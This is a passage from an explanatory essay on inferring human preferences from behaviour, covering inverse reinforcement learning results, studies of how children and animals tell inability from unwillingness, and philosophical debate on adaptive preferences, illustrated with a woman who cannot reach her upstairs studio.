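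Some limits can be modelled as part of either the planner or the transitions. Suppose she knows the sequence but forgets it after the second button. If the state includes only the room and the buttons pressed so far, her forgetting is part of the planner. Adding what she remembers to the state makes forgetting a transition, which an observer could see if they could inspect her memory. Adding detail to the state can therefore move a limit out of the planner, but only if the assistant can observe that detail.

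### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described the same difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He calls the problem "easy" because the solver gets unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano thought the general problem was wide open.

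Christiano also explained that better predictions wouldn't solve the problem. A perfect model of the woman would predict that she stays downstairs, and an assistant that copied her would stay there too. To do better than her, the assistant has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. He therefore called the model of her errors "the main affair", and he doubted that writing one would be easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He accepted that simple error models can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another.

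Armstrong and Mindermann proposed supplying the missing information through *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree with each other. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, gave an example of such an assumption, that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing.

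Gorman and Armstrong expressed the gap as an inequality, $H(R,p) > H(\pi)$, where $H$ is the uncertainty in bits. Suppose the woman may or may not want to use the studio, and may or may not be able to work out the lift's buttons, with all four combinations equally likely. Identifying the combination takes 2 bits. She uses the lift in only one of the four, so learning whether she uses it provides 0.81 bits on average. If she doesn't, three equally likely combinations remain. The inequality shows that behaviour leaves the answer open. It doesn't prove the conjecture about simplicity, because a short program can generate both a policy and the wants behind it.

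Her answers to questions also count as behaviour in this sense, since the policy includes everything she would say. If she says that she would love to paint but can't manage the buttons, the assistant has to assume that she is sincere and understands her own difficulty. These assumptions are often reasonable, but they are not part of the theorem.

Evidence about how a person reaches decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagined Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money and have judged from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both, but her reasoning would differ, so someone who could observe it would know which goal she had. Observing it in a human brain would require knowing what the brain's internal signals mean.

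### Learning how a person plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They represented it with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy, and they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption still allows the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what she wanted in some of the tasks.

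They tested this on random 14-by-14 grids with 12 simulated people. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were too confident or too cautious about slipping. Half of them also chose partly at random. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred reward function:

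| How the method treated the planner | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed it was optimal apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Learned it from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it, without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is close to what one would expect from the theorem. Without an assumption linking the planner to rationality, the method learned almost nothing useful about what people wanted. Yet it predicted their behaviour better than the version that started from an optimal planner. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 63.6% for that version. An assistant therefore can't confirm that it has understood what someone wants by checking how well it predicts what she does.

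When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the method that learned the planner from known rewards recovered 86.9% of the reward, less than the 98.1% recovered by an exact planning calculation. The exact calculation did much worse with some simulated people who chose partly at random, recovering only 8.7% in two cases.

The assumption that the woman in the house is close to optimal could be wrong. If she can climb the stairs but wrongly believes she would fall, an assistant that expects sensible choices will tend to conclude that she doesn't care about painting. Known rewards would help more, but only if the assistant had seen her in similar situations where it knew what she wanted.

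### Learning what a person believes

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied people whose mistakes come from false beliefs about what their actions do. Their method looks for beliefs under which a person's actions would have been nearly optimal, then works out where the person was trying to go and chooses the action that would actually lead there.

In a test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander. They often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and the method estimated that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. With assistance based on this estimate, they landed safely significantly more often. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that the estimate was useful, although nobody could check it against the players' actual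 beliefs.

The method relies on four main assumptions. The person must act almost optimally given her beliefs, and those beliefs must stay the same. The observer must know what she wanted in the training tasks and what her actions really do. Using several different tasks is important because, from only one, the observer could conclude that she expects every action to take her straight to the goal. In simulations, estimating rewards and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than starting with known rewards.

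In the house, the assistant might use this approach to learn that the woman wrongly thinks she can't climb the stairs. But it would first have to know that she can, because her actual chance of success is part of what her actions do. It would also have to know, on some occasions, that she wanted something upstairs.

A known bias can even make wants easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a choice near a hole in which a rational person moves away whatever she prefers, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The same could happen in the earlier example of the stairs, where the woman valued reaching the studio at 5 and each attempt at −3. Her knee gave way half the time, so she sensibly stayed downstairs. An optimist in her position might expect to succeed nine times in ten, and she would try, because $0.9 \times 5 - 3$ is greater than 0. Her attempt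 would show that she wanted to paint, and its outcome would provide evidence about her ability. But the assistant would have to know that she was an optimist to estimate how much she wanted to paint.

### Results from 2026

Recent work still relies on assumptions about the planner but weakens some of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the detailed model of how people make mistakes with only an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. The method keeps every reward function under which everyone's shortfall stays within their limit.

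For example, suppose the rewards for an hour in each of the four rooms are never negative and add up to 1. The woman can reach all four rooms and chooses the kitchen. If her choice falls short of the best room by at most 0.2, the studio can be worth at most 0.2 more to her than the kitchen. If the limit is 1, her choice rules out nothing. Kim and colleagues proved that people who all perform imperfectly can together reveal which reward functions make the best policy optimal, as long as their behaviour is varied enough and the stated limits are correct. The proof also requires that everyone share the same reward function and that the observer know the transition function. The limit on the woman's mistakes is a normative assumption that the observer can't infer from her behaviour.

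*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers two players, one of whom responds to the other's policy. Even when the observer knows how the responding player balances reward against randomness, the exact reward function can be impossible to recover from a single pair of policies. The paper instead proposes a method for finding a reward function that approximately preserves how the players behave.

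Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows both the planner and the transition function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the standard result for people who are rational apart from a known kind of randomness. Attach any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state $s$. Then add

$$\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

to the reward for each action, where $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ is the average potential of the next state and $\gamma$ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The person's behaviour stays exactly the same.

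This matters for the stairlift. Suppose the woman can't climb, the assistant knows this, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Give the studio a potential of 10 and every other room a potential of 0. Her rewards downstairs don't change, because nothing she does there leads to the studio. If someone carried her up, her reward for leaving the studio would be 10 higher, and her reward for each hour she stayed would be 1 higher. Staying for ever would also add 10 in total, since $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so she would have no new reason to stay or leave.

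Once she has a lift, the original and altered reward functions no longer predict the same behaviour. If the studio is worth slightly less to her than the other rooms under the original rewards, she would seldom use the lift. Under the altered rewards, she would use it often, because every trip would earn her the extra 10. Even an assistant that knew how she planned, what her body could do and how she would behave in every room before the lift was installed couldn't tell which would happen.

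## How children and adults judge competence and motivation

People rely on normative assumptions every day when they judge whether someone was unable or unwilling to do something. Developmental psychologists have studied which assumptions children make. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that observers assume people choose the action with the greatest expected reward after subtracting its cost.

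If an action $a$ leads to an outcome $s$, its utility is

$$U(a,s) = R(s) - C(a),$$

where $R(s)$ is how much the person values the outcome and $C(a)$ is what the action costs her. A more competent person pays a lower cost for the same action, and a more motivated person gets a higher reward from the same outcome. If every action would cost her more than it brings, she does nothing. Observers then reason backwards from what she does, using Bayes' rule:

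$$P(R,C \mid a) \propto P(a \mid R,C)\,P(R,C).$$

The left side is the probability of a combination of rewards and costs, given her action. The right side multiplies the probability of that action under that combination by the probability of the combination before her action was observed.

Observers have to infer rewards and costs together, because an action shows only which of the two is larger. If the woman in the house goes up to her studio, the reward of being there might be 5 and the cost of the climb 3, or they might be 50 and 48. If she stays downstairs, the reward may be low or the cost high. She could even enjoy the climb itself, but Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people consider such explanations only when the usual one, a costly action with a rewarding outcome, doesn't fit.

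The theory resembles the earlier rule that the woman tries the stairs only if $pv > c$, but its simple version leaves out $p$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, so a bad knee appears as a high cost. An observer who correctly infers a high cost still doesn't know whether she can't get upstairs or could but would be in severe pain.

### How a known preference reveals a poor climber

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, asked whether five- and six-year-olds could tell which of two puppets was unable to climb when neither had tried. The experimenter told each child that Cookie Monster liked cookies better than crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of the puppets could climb a tall box. With both treats on a short box, each puppet took the cookie. The experimenter then moved the cookie to the tall box, and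 each puppet took the cracker.

The puppets behaved identically, but their choices support different conclusions. To see why, suppose climbing the short box lowers either puppet's utility $U$ by 1, while climbing the tall box lowers it by 2 for a good climber and 8 for a poor one. A cracker adds 3 for both puppets. A cookie adds 7 for Cookie Monster and 3 for Grover. Each puppet usually picks the better option but sometimes makes a mistake, so it chooses each treat with a probability proportional to $e^U$.

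| Puppet | Utility of the cracker | Utility of the cookie on the tall box | Chance of taking the cracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie Monster, good climber | 2 | 5 | 4.7% |
| Cookie Monster, poor climber | 2 | −1 | 95.3% |
| Grover, good climber | 2 | 1 | 73.1% |
| Grover, poor climber | 2 | −5 | 99.9% |

If each puppet is equally likely beforehand to be a good or a poor climber, Bayes' rule gives

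$$P(\text{Cookie Monster is poor} \mid \text{cracker}) = \frac{0.953}{0.953+0.047} \approx 0.95,$$

$$P(\text{Grover is poor} \mid \text{cracker}) = \frac{0.999}{0.999+0.731} \approx 0.58.$$

Cookie Monster gave up something he loves, which a good climber would rarely do. Because Grover gave up nothing, his choice is weak evidence of whether he can climb. The children also knew that exactly one puppet couldn't climb, which makes the probability that it is Cookie Monster about 94%.

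Twelve of the 16 children picked Cookie Monster. Another 16 children saw a version with clover leaves and daisies, in which Grover had the strong preference, and 13 of them picked Grover. If all 32 had guessed, 25 or more would have given the expected answer in only about one in a thousand experiments. The experimenter gave the children a lot of help, though, by telling them what each puppet liked, repeating it, and correcting those who had forgotten.

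Children can also work out a preference without being told, if they see someone choose between the same options when both take equal effort and when one takes more. In another experiment, the puppet Ernie took a banana over a watermelon slice when both were on a short box, but took the watermelon when the banana was on a tall one. Although he had chosen each fruit once, 12 of 16 children said he liked the banana more. In a control condition, the fruit lay on the table beside the boxes, so reaching it took the same effort each time, and only 7 of 16 children gave the corresponding answer.

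Similarly, if a visitor left paints in the living room and the woman used them every day, the assistant would have evidence that she likes painting. Her absence from the studio would then be stronger evidence that the climb is hard for her. But she might enjoy painting only when other people are around, in which case her painting downstairs would be weak evidence that she wants to paint in the studio.

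Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also asked children to set up a test themselves. They gave each child a treat the puppet liked and one it liked less, and asked where to put them to find out whether the puppet could climb. Fourteen of 16 children put the preferred treat on the tall box. This is a sensible test, since reaching the top would show that the puppet can climb, but if it stays down, the conclusion depends on how much it wanted the treat.

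### Different goals behind the same obstacle

Before they can walk, infants seem to infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they will make to reach it. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 infants animations of a round character and two target characters. The round character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but turned back from a medium one. For the other target, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one. Then both targets stood at equal distances on level ground, and the round character repeatedly approached one of them.

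Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. If they had inferred that the character preferred the target it had worked harder to reach, they should have looked longer when it chose the other. They did so in all three experiments, each of which showed cost in a different way:

| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time when it chose the target it had worked less for | Looking time when it chose the target it had worked harder for |
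|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers of different heights | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps of different steepness | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps of different widths | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

The three experiments together make it unlikely that infants were responding only to height or distance. Liu and colleagues also compared several computer models, and only a model that combined abstract costs with abstract rewards could explain both these results and earlier ones. However, looking times are an indirect measure. They show that one ending surprised infants more, but the explanation based on costs and rewards is an interpretation.

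The design helps separate ability from willingness. Suppose the low, medium and high barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to clear. The first target must then be worth between 1 and 2 units to the character, and the second between 2 and 3. The character cleared the medium barrier to reach the second target, so it must have been unwilling, rather than unable, when it refused the same barrier for the first. Its refusal of the high barrier is ambiguous because it never cleared a barrier that high.

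If the woman had once gone upstairs to close a window, the assistant could reason in the same way, as long as her knee hadn't got worse since. But she has never used the stairs, so every refusal is like the character's refusal of the high barrier. Liu and colleagues also tested only physical effort. They left open whether infants understand that people avoid risk or mental effort, and a fear of falling could keep her downstairs even if the climb were easy.

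### Failed attempts and people who do nothing

Some experiments directly test whether observers distinguish inability from unwillingness. Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, studied chimpanzees that were used to a person passing them food. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes the design. The person passed food through a glass panel several times and then, on some trials, didn't. When he was unwilling, he stared at the food, ate it himself or teased the chimpanzee with it. The researchers matched each of these with two situations in which he was unable to hand it over, keeping the food's movements and the direction of his gaze as similar as possible. For example, one match for teasing was a clumsy attempt in which he dropped the food on its way to the chimpanzee.

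The chimpanzees produced more behaviours and left earlier when the person was unwilling than when he was unable. They had no training in the task, so they were probably responding to something they already noticed in people. It is less clear whether they understood his intentions or had learned that certain movements mean food is unlikely to arrive. Matching the movements in the two conditions makes the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out, because dropping a grape never looks exactly the same as teasing a chimpanzee with one.

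Similar studies with other species have given mostly positive results. Canteloup and Meunier (2019), in *Correction*, reanalysed their test of 15 Tonkean macaques to correct statistical errors. The monkeys still tried to grab food from an unwilling person's hand more often than from an unable or distracted person's, and they begged less from the unwilling person. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* makes a similar claim about dogs.

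Related tests with chimpanzees have given conflicting results. *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, the original macaque paper, describes one in which young children, chimpanzees and orangutans first learned that a marker showed where food was. An experimenter then put the marker on one box deliberately and dropped it on another by accident, and all three groups chose the deliberately marked box more often. A later experiment with a similar method found no such effect in chimpanzees.

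The evidence most relevant to the woman in the house comes from 13-month-old infants. Laure Legrain used a gutter that let an experimenter roll a toy down to the infant. The gutter was meant to make the experimenter's behaviour look almost the same whether she was unwilling or unable to pass the toy. In one experiment, she stayed still in both conditions, and the infants reacted no differently. In another, she made a movement towards the gutter in both conditions. The infants looked away more often and for longer when she was unwilling, and looked at her more when she was unable.

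The infants may have needed to see her do something before they could interpret why the toy never came. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* separates two kinds of intention that help explain this. An *intention-in-action* guides what someone is doing now, and observers can often see it in that person's movements. A *prior intention*, such as a plan to walk the dog tomorrow, may have no visible effect yet. Teasing and clumsy attempts provide evidence about intentions-in-action, but the woman's days downstairs provide no such evidence about climbing the stairs.

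Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* that people tend to hesitate when two options have similar utilities. If the woman stopped at the foot of the stairs each morning, looked up and turned away, an observer might conclude that she had some reason to go up and some reason not to. But the observer couldn't tell from her hesitation whether the obstacle was pain, fear or a lack of time.

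Observers who see no attempt can also use visible constraints to tell inability from unwillingness. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* discusses an experiment by Gergely and colleagues in which an actor switched on a light by touching it with their head. Infants copied this method more often when the actor's hands were free than when they were occupied. The infants may have reasoned that someone with free hands could have used them and must have had a reason not to. If the woman had her leg in a plaster cast, an observer could likewise explain her absence from the studio without seeing her try the stairs.

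### Judging someone who refuses to help

When an observer doesn't know how competent or motivated someone is, evidence about one should change what he believes about the other. Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2013), in *Not so innocent*, give the example of Sally, who watches a child struggle to reach a package on a high shop shelf and does nothing. Adults are likely to judge her more harshly if she is a college basketball player than if she is 4 feet 11 inches tall. The basketball player could easily have helped, so her inaction suggests that she didn't care, whereas the shorter woman might have cared but been unable to reach the shelf.

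The puppet calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose an observer doesn't know whether a puppet climbs well, or whether it loves cookies like Cookie Monster or is indifferent to them like Grover, and considers all four combinations equally likely. After the puppet takes the cracker, the probability that it loves cookies falls from 50% to 37%. It then drops to 6% if the observer learns that the puppet climbs well, or rises to 49% if the observer learns that it climbs poorly.

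*Not so innocent* tested whether toddlers reason this way about people who refuse to help. The toddlers, who were about 21 months old on average, watched two puppets press a button to make a toy play music. One puppet succeeded on its first attempt, while the other needed six to eight. When the experimenter asked which puppet they wanted to play with, 15 of the 16 toddlers who chose picked the more competent one.

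In a second experiment, a parent asked each puppet for help with the toy. Both puppets looked at the toy, said "No!" and hid under the table. Both had already made the toy work, so both could have helped, but helping would have been harder for the less competent one. Twelve of 16 two-year-olds still preferred to play with the more competent puppet. The three-year-olds split evenly, 13 to 13, although the paper elsewhere gives the size of this group as 23.

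The abstract calls this a reversal of the younger children's preference, but an even split is weaker than a reversal. The three-year-olds may have partly excused the less competent puppet, or they may have forgotten which was which. To check whether children this age could remember, the researchers tested another group of three-year-olds, whose parents asked each puppet whether it had a similar toy at home. Both puppets said "No!", so the children had no reason to blame either one. Six of eight preferred the competent puppet. If the children were guessing, at least six would choose that puppet about 14% of the time, so the check doesn't rule out forgetting.

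*The Naïve Utility Calculus* reports further experiments that tested more directly which puppet two-year-olds thought was nicer. They normally chose the competent one. After both puppets refused to help, they still preferred to play with the competent puppet but judged the less competent one to be nicer. This fits the theory better, because children can want to play with a skilled puppet and still think that puppet should have helped. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024) reports that toddlers also consider how hard a task is for the person who needs help.

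Adults often have to judge effort as well as competence. Suppose someone fails to lift a 25-kilogram box. She may be trying her hardest but able to lift only 20 kilograms, or she may be able to lift 40 but be using half her strength. The force on the box is the same in both cases. An observer will probably conclude that she is weak if her arms tremble, and that she isn't trying hard if she looks relaxed, though some people hide strain well.

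Comparing people can help, as it did with the two puppets, but it can also mislead. Someone who has seen many women of the same age climb similar stairs will expect the climb to take the woman in the house very little effort, and so attribute her absence from the studio to a lack of interest. If her knee is much worse than average, the comparison will mislead him.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

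People act on the costs and rewards they expect, which may differ from the real ones. Children have some understanding of this. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* describes an experiment in which four-year-olds saw two puppets choose a rambutan, an unfamiliar fruit, over an African cucumber. One puppet then said "yuck". When the experimenter asked which puppet had never seen the fruits before, the children correctly picked the disappointed one.

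The disappointed puppet revealed its ignorance by trying the fruit, but a person who overestimates how hard an action is may never do anything that reveals her mistake. If the woman wrongly believes that she can't climb the stairs, she will avoid them, and neither she nor an observer will see that she could have climbed them.

This can make the inference from known preferences badly overconfident. In the earlier example, an observer who saw Cookie Monster take the cracker was 95% sure that he was a poor climber, but that assumed good climbers know they are good. If 30% of good climbers mistakenly expect the tall box to take 8 units of effort, a good climber would take the cracker about 32% of the time, and the probability that Cookie Monster is a poor climber falls to about 75%.

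More observations make the difference larger. After ten identical choices, an observer who didn't allow for mistaken beliefs would be almost certain that Cookie Monster couldn't climb. One who allowed for lasting mistaken beliefs would settle at about 77% certainty, because a poor climber and a good climber who thinks he is poor make the same choices.

Other observers wouldn't necessarily correct the error. If ten people watched Cookie Monster and all assumed that he knew his own abilities, they would reach the same conclusion whether or not he was mistaken. Their agreement would be good evidence only if they had separate reasons for it, for example, if one of them had seen him fall.

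The experiments don't test whether people judge real abilities accurately. A puppet can't climb anything by itself, so the "correct" answer is the one that follows from the experimenter's story and the assumption that puppets act sensibly. The results are good evidence about how children reason, but to find out how often such reasoning is right, researchers would need to compare people's judgements with an independent measure of what someone can do.

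Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say that the naïve utility calculus describes how people *think* others decide, and they note that utility theory fails to predict real behaviour in many economic settings. They compare the calculus to intuitive physics, which is oversimplified but works well enough for everyday purposes. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (2025) presents a computational model of how people decide whom to learn from. The model infers others' preferences using a related assumption, that people choose better options more often.

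Scientists can make the same mistake about whole species. Yamamoto (2021), in *"Unwilling" versus "Unable"*, warns that researchers often attribute behaviours seen only in humans to cognitive abilities they assume other animals lack, but those animals may have the abilities and not use them. For instance, wild bonobos virtually never use tools to get food, but captive bonobos do, so the absence of this behaviour in the wild doesn't mean the species is incapable of it. Bonobos can learn the skill under some conditions, as the captive ones did, though a particular wild bonobo may be unable to use a tool today because she never had the chance to learn.

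## Preferences that adapt to what is out of reach

Inability can make a person unwilling. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce *adaptive preferences*, which people form or weaken because an option is out of reach. The fox is both unable and unwilling to eat the grapes, and he is unwilling only because he can't reach them.

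Elster raised adaptive preferences as a problem for utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, fencing off the vine would not harm the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, since he no longer wants the grapes. But he stopped wanting them because he expected to go without, so his lack of desire can hardly justify the fence.

The same standard would give a household assistant a bad incentive. Suppose the woman can't climb the stairs to the studio, and a day there was once worth 5 more to her than a day downstairs. Over the years, that difference has shrunk to zero. A stairlift would once have been worth 5 a day to her and is now worth nothing, so the assistant could have eliminated her unsatisfied want just by waiting.

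### Sour grapes and deliberate contentment

People also change their wants on purpose, which Elster called *character planning*. Stoics and Buddhists, for example, train themselves to want less. A woman who knows her knee won't recover might take up the piano and teach herself to stop longing for the studio. Elster thought character planning was compatible with autonomy but that sour grapes undermined it. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, he saw sour grapes as an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable.

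Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, found three versions of this distinction in Elster's book and rejected all of them:

- Adaptation is a causal process, while planning is a conscious strategy. But conscious strategies have causes too.
- Adaptation is unconscious. But people usually become hungry or sleepy without deciding to, and this doesn't threaten their autonomy.
- Drives shape adapted preferences, while a person's wishes about her own wants guide planning. But the philosopher Marilyn Friedman described a woman, brought up to obey her husband, who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes that she did. She seems more autonomous if she keeps her dislike than if she suppresses it.

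Colburn proposed that adaptation involves *covert influence*, meaning that the person cannot be aware of what explains her preference. Someone can learn what causes hunger and still be hungry, but the fox could hardly go on believing the grapes are sour if he admitted he believes it only because they are too high. By this standard, if the woman says she gave up painting because of her knee and doesn't miss it, her lack of interest is probably not adaptive. If she insists the stairs had nothing to do with it, she may be right, or the influence may be covert.

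Awareness may not be enough for autonomy, however. In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003), David Zimmerman argued that people can also compromise their autonomy by deliberately resigning themselves to their situation.

An observer who sees only the woman's choices can't tell adaptation from planning. Elster suggested that adaptation usually lowers the value of inaccessible options, while planning raises the value of accessible ones. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, replied that ordinary utility theory has difficulty expressing this distinction because it has no absolute zero. Suppose the studio starts at 5 and every room downstairs at 0. Adaptation might lower the studio to −1, or planning might raise every downstairs room to 6. Either way, the studio is worth 1 less than any room downstairs, and she makes the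 same choices.

Elster also thought that adaptation tends to overshoot. The woman needs only to be content downstairs, but she might come to despise the studio. Overshooting would be a useful sign of adaptation if it were reliable, but Mongin noted that Elster offered no test of it. Cases that mix adaptation with planning would also complicate a test. A soldier who asks to go to the front may hope that combat will make him braver, which is planning. If he then becomes excessively indifferent to danger, combat may have changed him in ways he never intended.

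Unwillingness can also cause inability. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the sirens, whose singing lured sailors. If the woman had locked the studio and given away the key because she kept painting all night, an assistant that opened the door would defeat her purpose.

### Elster's conditions for an autonomous preference

Elster did not find a definition of autonomy that satisfied him, but he suggested two partial conditions, which Mongin discusses.

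On one test, a person's preferences are presumably autonomous if what she most wants is out of reach, because they haven't shrunk to fit her options. A woman who can't climb the stairs but longs for the studio passes. The assistant needs help when she instead says that the living room is her favourite place, but then the test is inconclusive, because her preference may or may not have adapted.

The other condition is that a change in what is available should not lead someone who strictly preferred one option to strictly prefer the other. The woman violates this condition if she preferred the studio to the living room when she could climb, and now prefers the living room because she can't. If she has only become indifferent between them, she doesn't violate it, even though she has lost interest in the studio.

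To apply this condition, the assistant would need to know her preferences with and without access, but it has watched her for only a year. It would also need to know why they changed. Mongin distinguishes preferences that depend on which options a person has from those that depend on her present situation. One of Elster's examples is a man who wants to be in Paris when he is in London, and in London when he is in Paris. He can always travel, so his options are the same in both cities and only his situation affects what he wants. Similarly, the woman may have lost interest in painting because arthritis makes it hard to hold a brush, which would still be true if a lift let her reach the room again.

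The two conditions can also conflict. In Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution, people come to imagine a fairer industrial society. Their actual society looks worse by comparison, and they may now rank it below preindustrial life, which they once ranked lower. They want something unattainable, which suggests autonomy, but they have also reversed a preference.

Mongin also doubted that people can always evaluate options they have never had. If the woman has never been inside her studio, she may have no settled opinion of it, and so no earlier preference to adapt.

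### Contentment as a measure of welfare

The economist Amartya Sen used adaptation to argue against judging people's welfare by how satisfied they are. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) describes his best-known example, a comparison of widows and widowers in India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. The widows had higher rates of malnutrition and related health problems, but only 2.5% described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers. A government that allocated healthcare by satisfaction would have put the widowers first. Sen proposed instead judging people's situation by what they are able to do and be, which he called the capability approach.

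The figures are strong evidence that satisfaction can be a poor guide to need. They are weaker evidence that anyone's preferences had changed, because they compare two groups at one time. The widows may have wanted good health as much as the widowers did but expected less, or they may have been less used to complaining. When the woman in the house says she doesn't mind staying downstairs, she too may be describing what she expects.

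Adaptation is also a problem for measures of freedom that score a set of options by how much the person values them. Suppose the woman values each of the three downstairs rooms at 2, then learns to value each at 3. If the score is the total, it rises from 6 to 9, although she can't reach any more rooms than before. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* presents this as a challenge to such measures, because adapting to a constraint doesn't make anyone freer. Potential empowerment avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what she values.

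The philosopher Martha Nussbaum agreed that satisfaction is a poor measure but rejected Elster's focus on how people form their preferences. Many adults have given up childhood dreams of being the world's best opera singer or basketball player, perhaps without noticing, and nobody distrusts their current career preferences for that reason. Nussbaum instead judged preferences by what people end up wanting. Videos by SEWA, an organization of self-employed women, make women more aware of their options, and she argued that the viewers' new preferences count as progress because economic independence and self-respect are valuable. If the videos had taught women to hide at home all day, nobody would call the result an improvement, however much the women had learned. Nussbaum therefore listed central capabilities, such as bodily health, that everyone should have whether or not they ask for them.

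### The charge of paternalism

Critics object that calling a preference "adaptive" gives outsiders an excuse to ignore what poor and oppressed people say they want. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader responded by changing the definition, so that the problem with adaptive preferences is that they don't lead to flourishing lives. People who have them may be autonomous and making reasonable choices from bad options. A malnourished widow who gives her food to her children, for instance, may care about them more than about herself, or expect them to support her later. Khader still thinks outsiders should sometimes intervene, but not on the grounds that people like the widow are confused.

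In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum acknowledged that her list includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. Part of her answer was that governments should aim to give people capabilities without requiring that they use them. An assistant could likewise make the studio reachable without pressing the woman to go there. This is a good answer when an unused option has no drawbacks for her, but a stairlift would narrow her staircase even if she never used it.

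*What are Adaptive Preferences?* argues that the dispute over adaptive preferences conflates two claims. A preference is *well-being adaptive* if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, usually because she formed it irrationally. It is *justice adaptive* if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to.

| Whose preference | Poor guide to her or his interests? | Poor guide to entitlements? |
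|---|---|---|
| A kidnap victim who wants to stay with the kidnapper | Yes | Yes |
| The fox, who has no right to the grapes | Yes | No |
| A widow who sensibly feeds her children first | No | Yes |
| Someone who wants to be well nourished | No | No |

The distinction is useful in the widow's case because a government can reject her acceptance of hunger as a reason to give widows less, without accusing her of deceiving herself.

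The paper also proposes identifying justice-adaptive preferences by asking whether someone formed the preference without a central capability. Someone who enters a religious order after a comfortable life has tried the material comforts she is giving up. Indifference to those comforts is weaker evidence that they don't matter when it comes from a woman who never had any. Nussbaum's approach risks being circular because it relies on people with reliable preferences to help settle the list of capabilities, but counts their preferences as reliable only if they already value what is on the list. Asking about access avoids this, since someone who has had a capability can still reject it.

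### Disability and contentment

Many disabled people say that they value their lives as they are, and outsiders often explain this away as sour grapes. Elizabeth Barnes challenged this explanation in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, her objection is that Nussbaum's approach counts physical disability as the lack of a central capability, such as bodily health. This implies that anyone who prefers a disabled life prefers something worse, and that the preference must be dismissed as adaptive. Disabled people could not then give evidence against the approach, because their contentment would count as further proof of adaptation.

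Barnes would instead distrust preferences that arise from social wrongs, such as an abused wife's wish to stay with her husband, but trust those based on facts about who someone is. A gay man may like being gay even though prejudice makes his life harder, and few people would call that sour grapes. She thinks disability belongs in the same category. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), however, Barnes argued that her view does not imply that it is permissible to withhold medical treatment from disabled people.

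*What are Adaptive Preferences?* defends the capability approach by arguing that most disabled people's bodies do not deprive them of central capabilities. It cites a first-person account, which Barnes herself quotes, of a world without sight or sound but rich in touch, and argues that the writer is using her senses, though not all five. When deaf people lack a central capability such as education, the paper attributes this to schools and other institutions designed for people who can hear. It makes an exception for conditions such as chronic pain and severe paralysis, which remove central capabilities however society is organized. In those cases it would set some preferences aside when deciding what people are entitled to, without calling anyone irrational.

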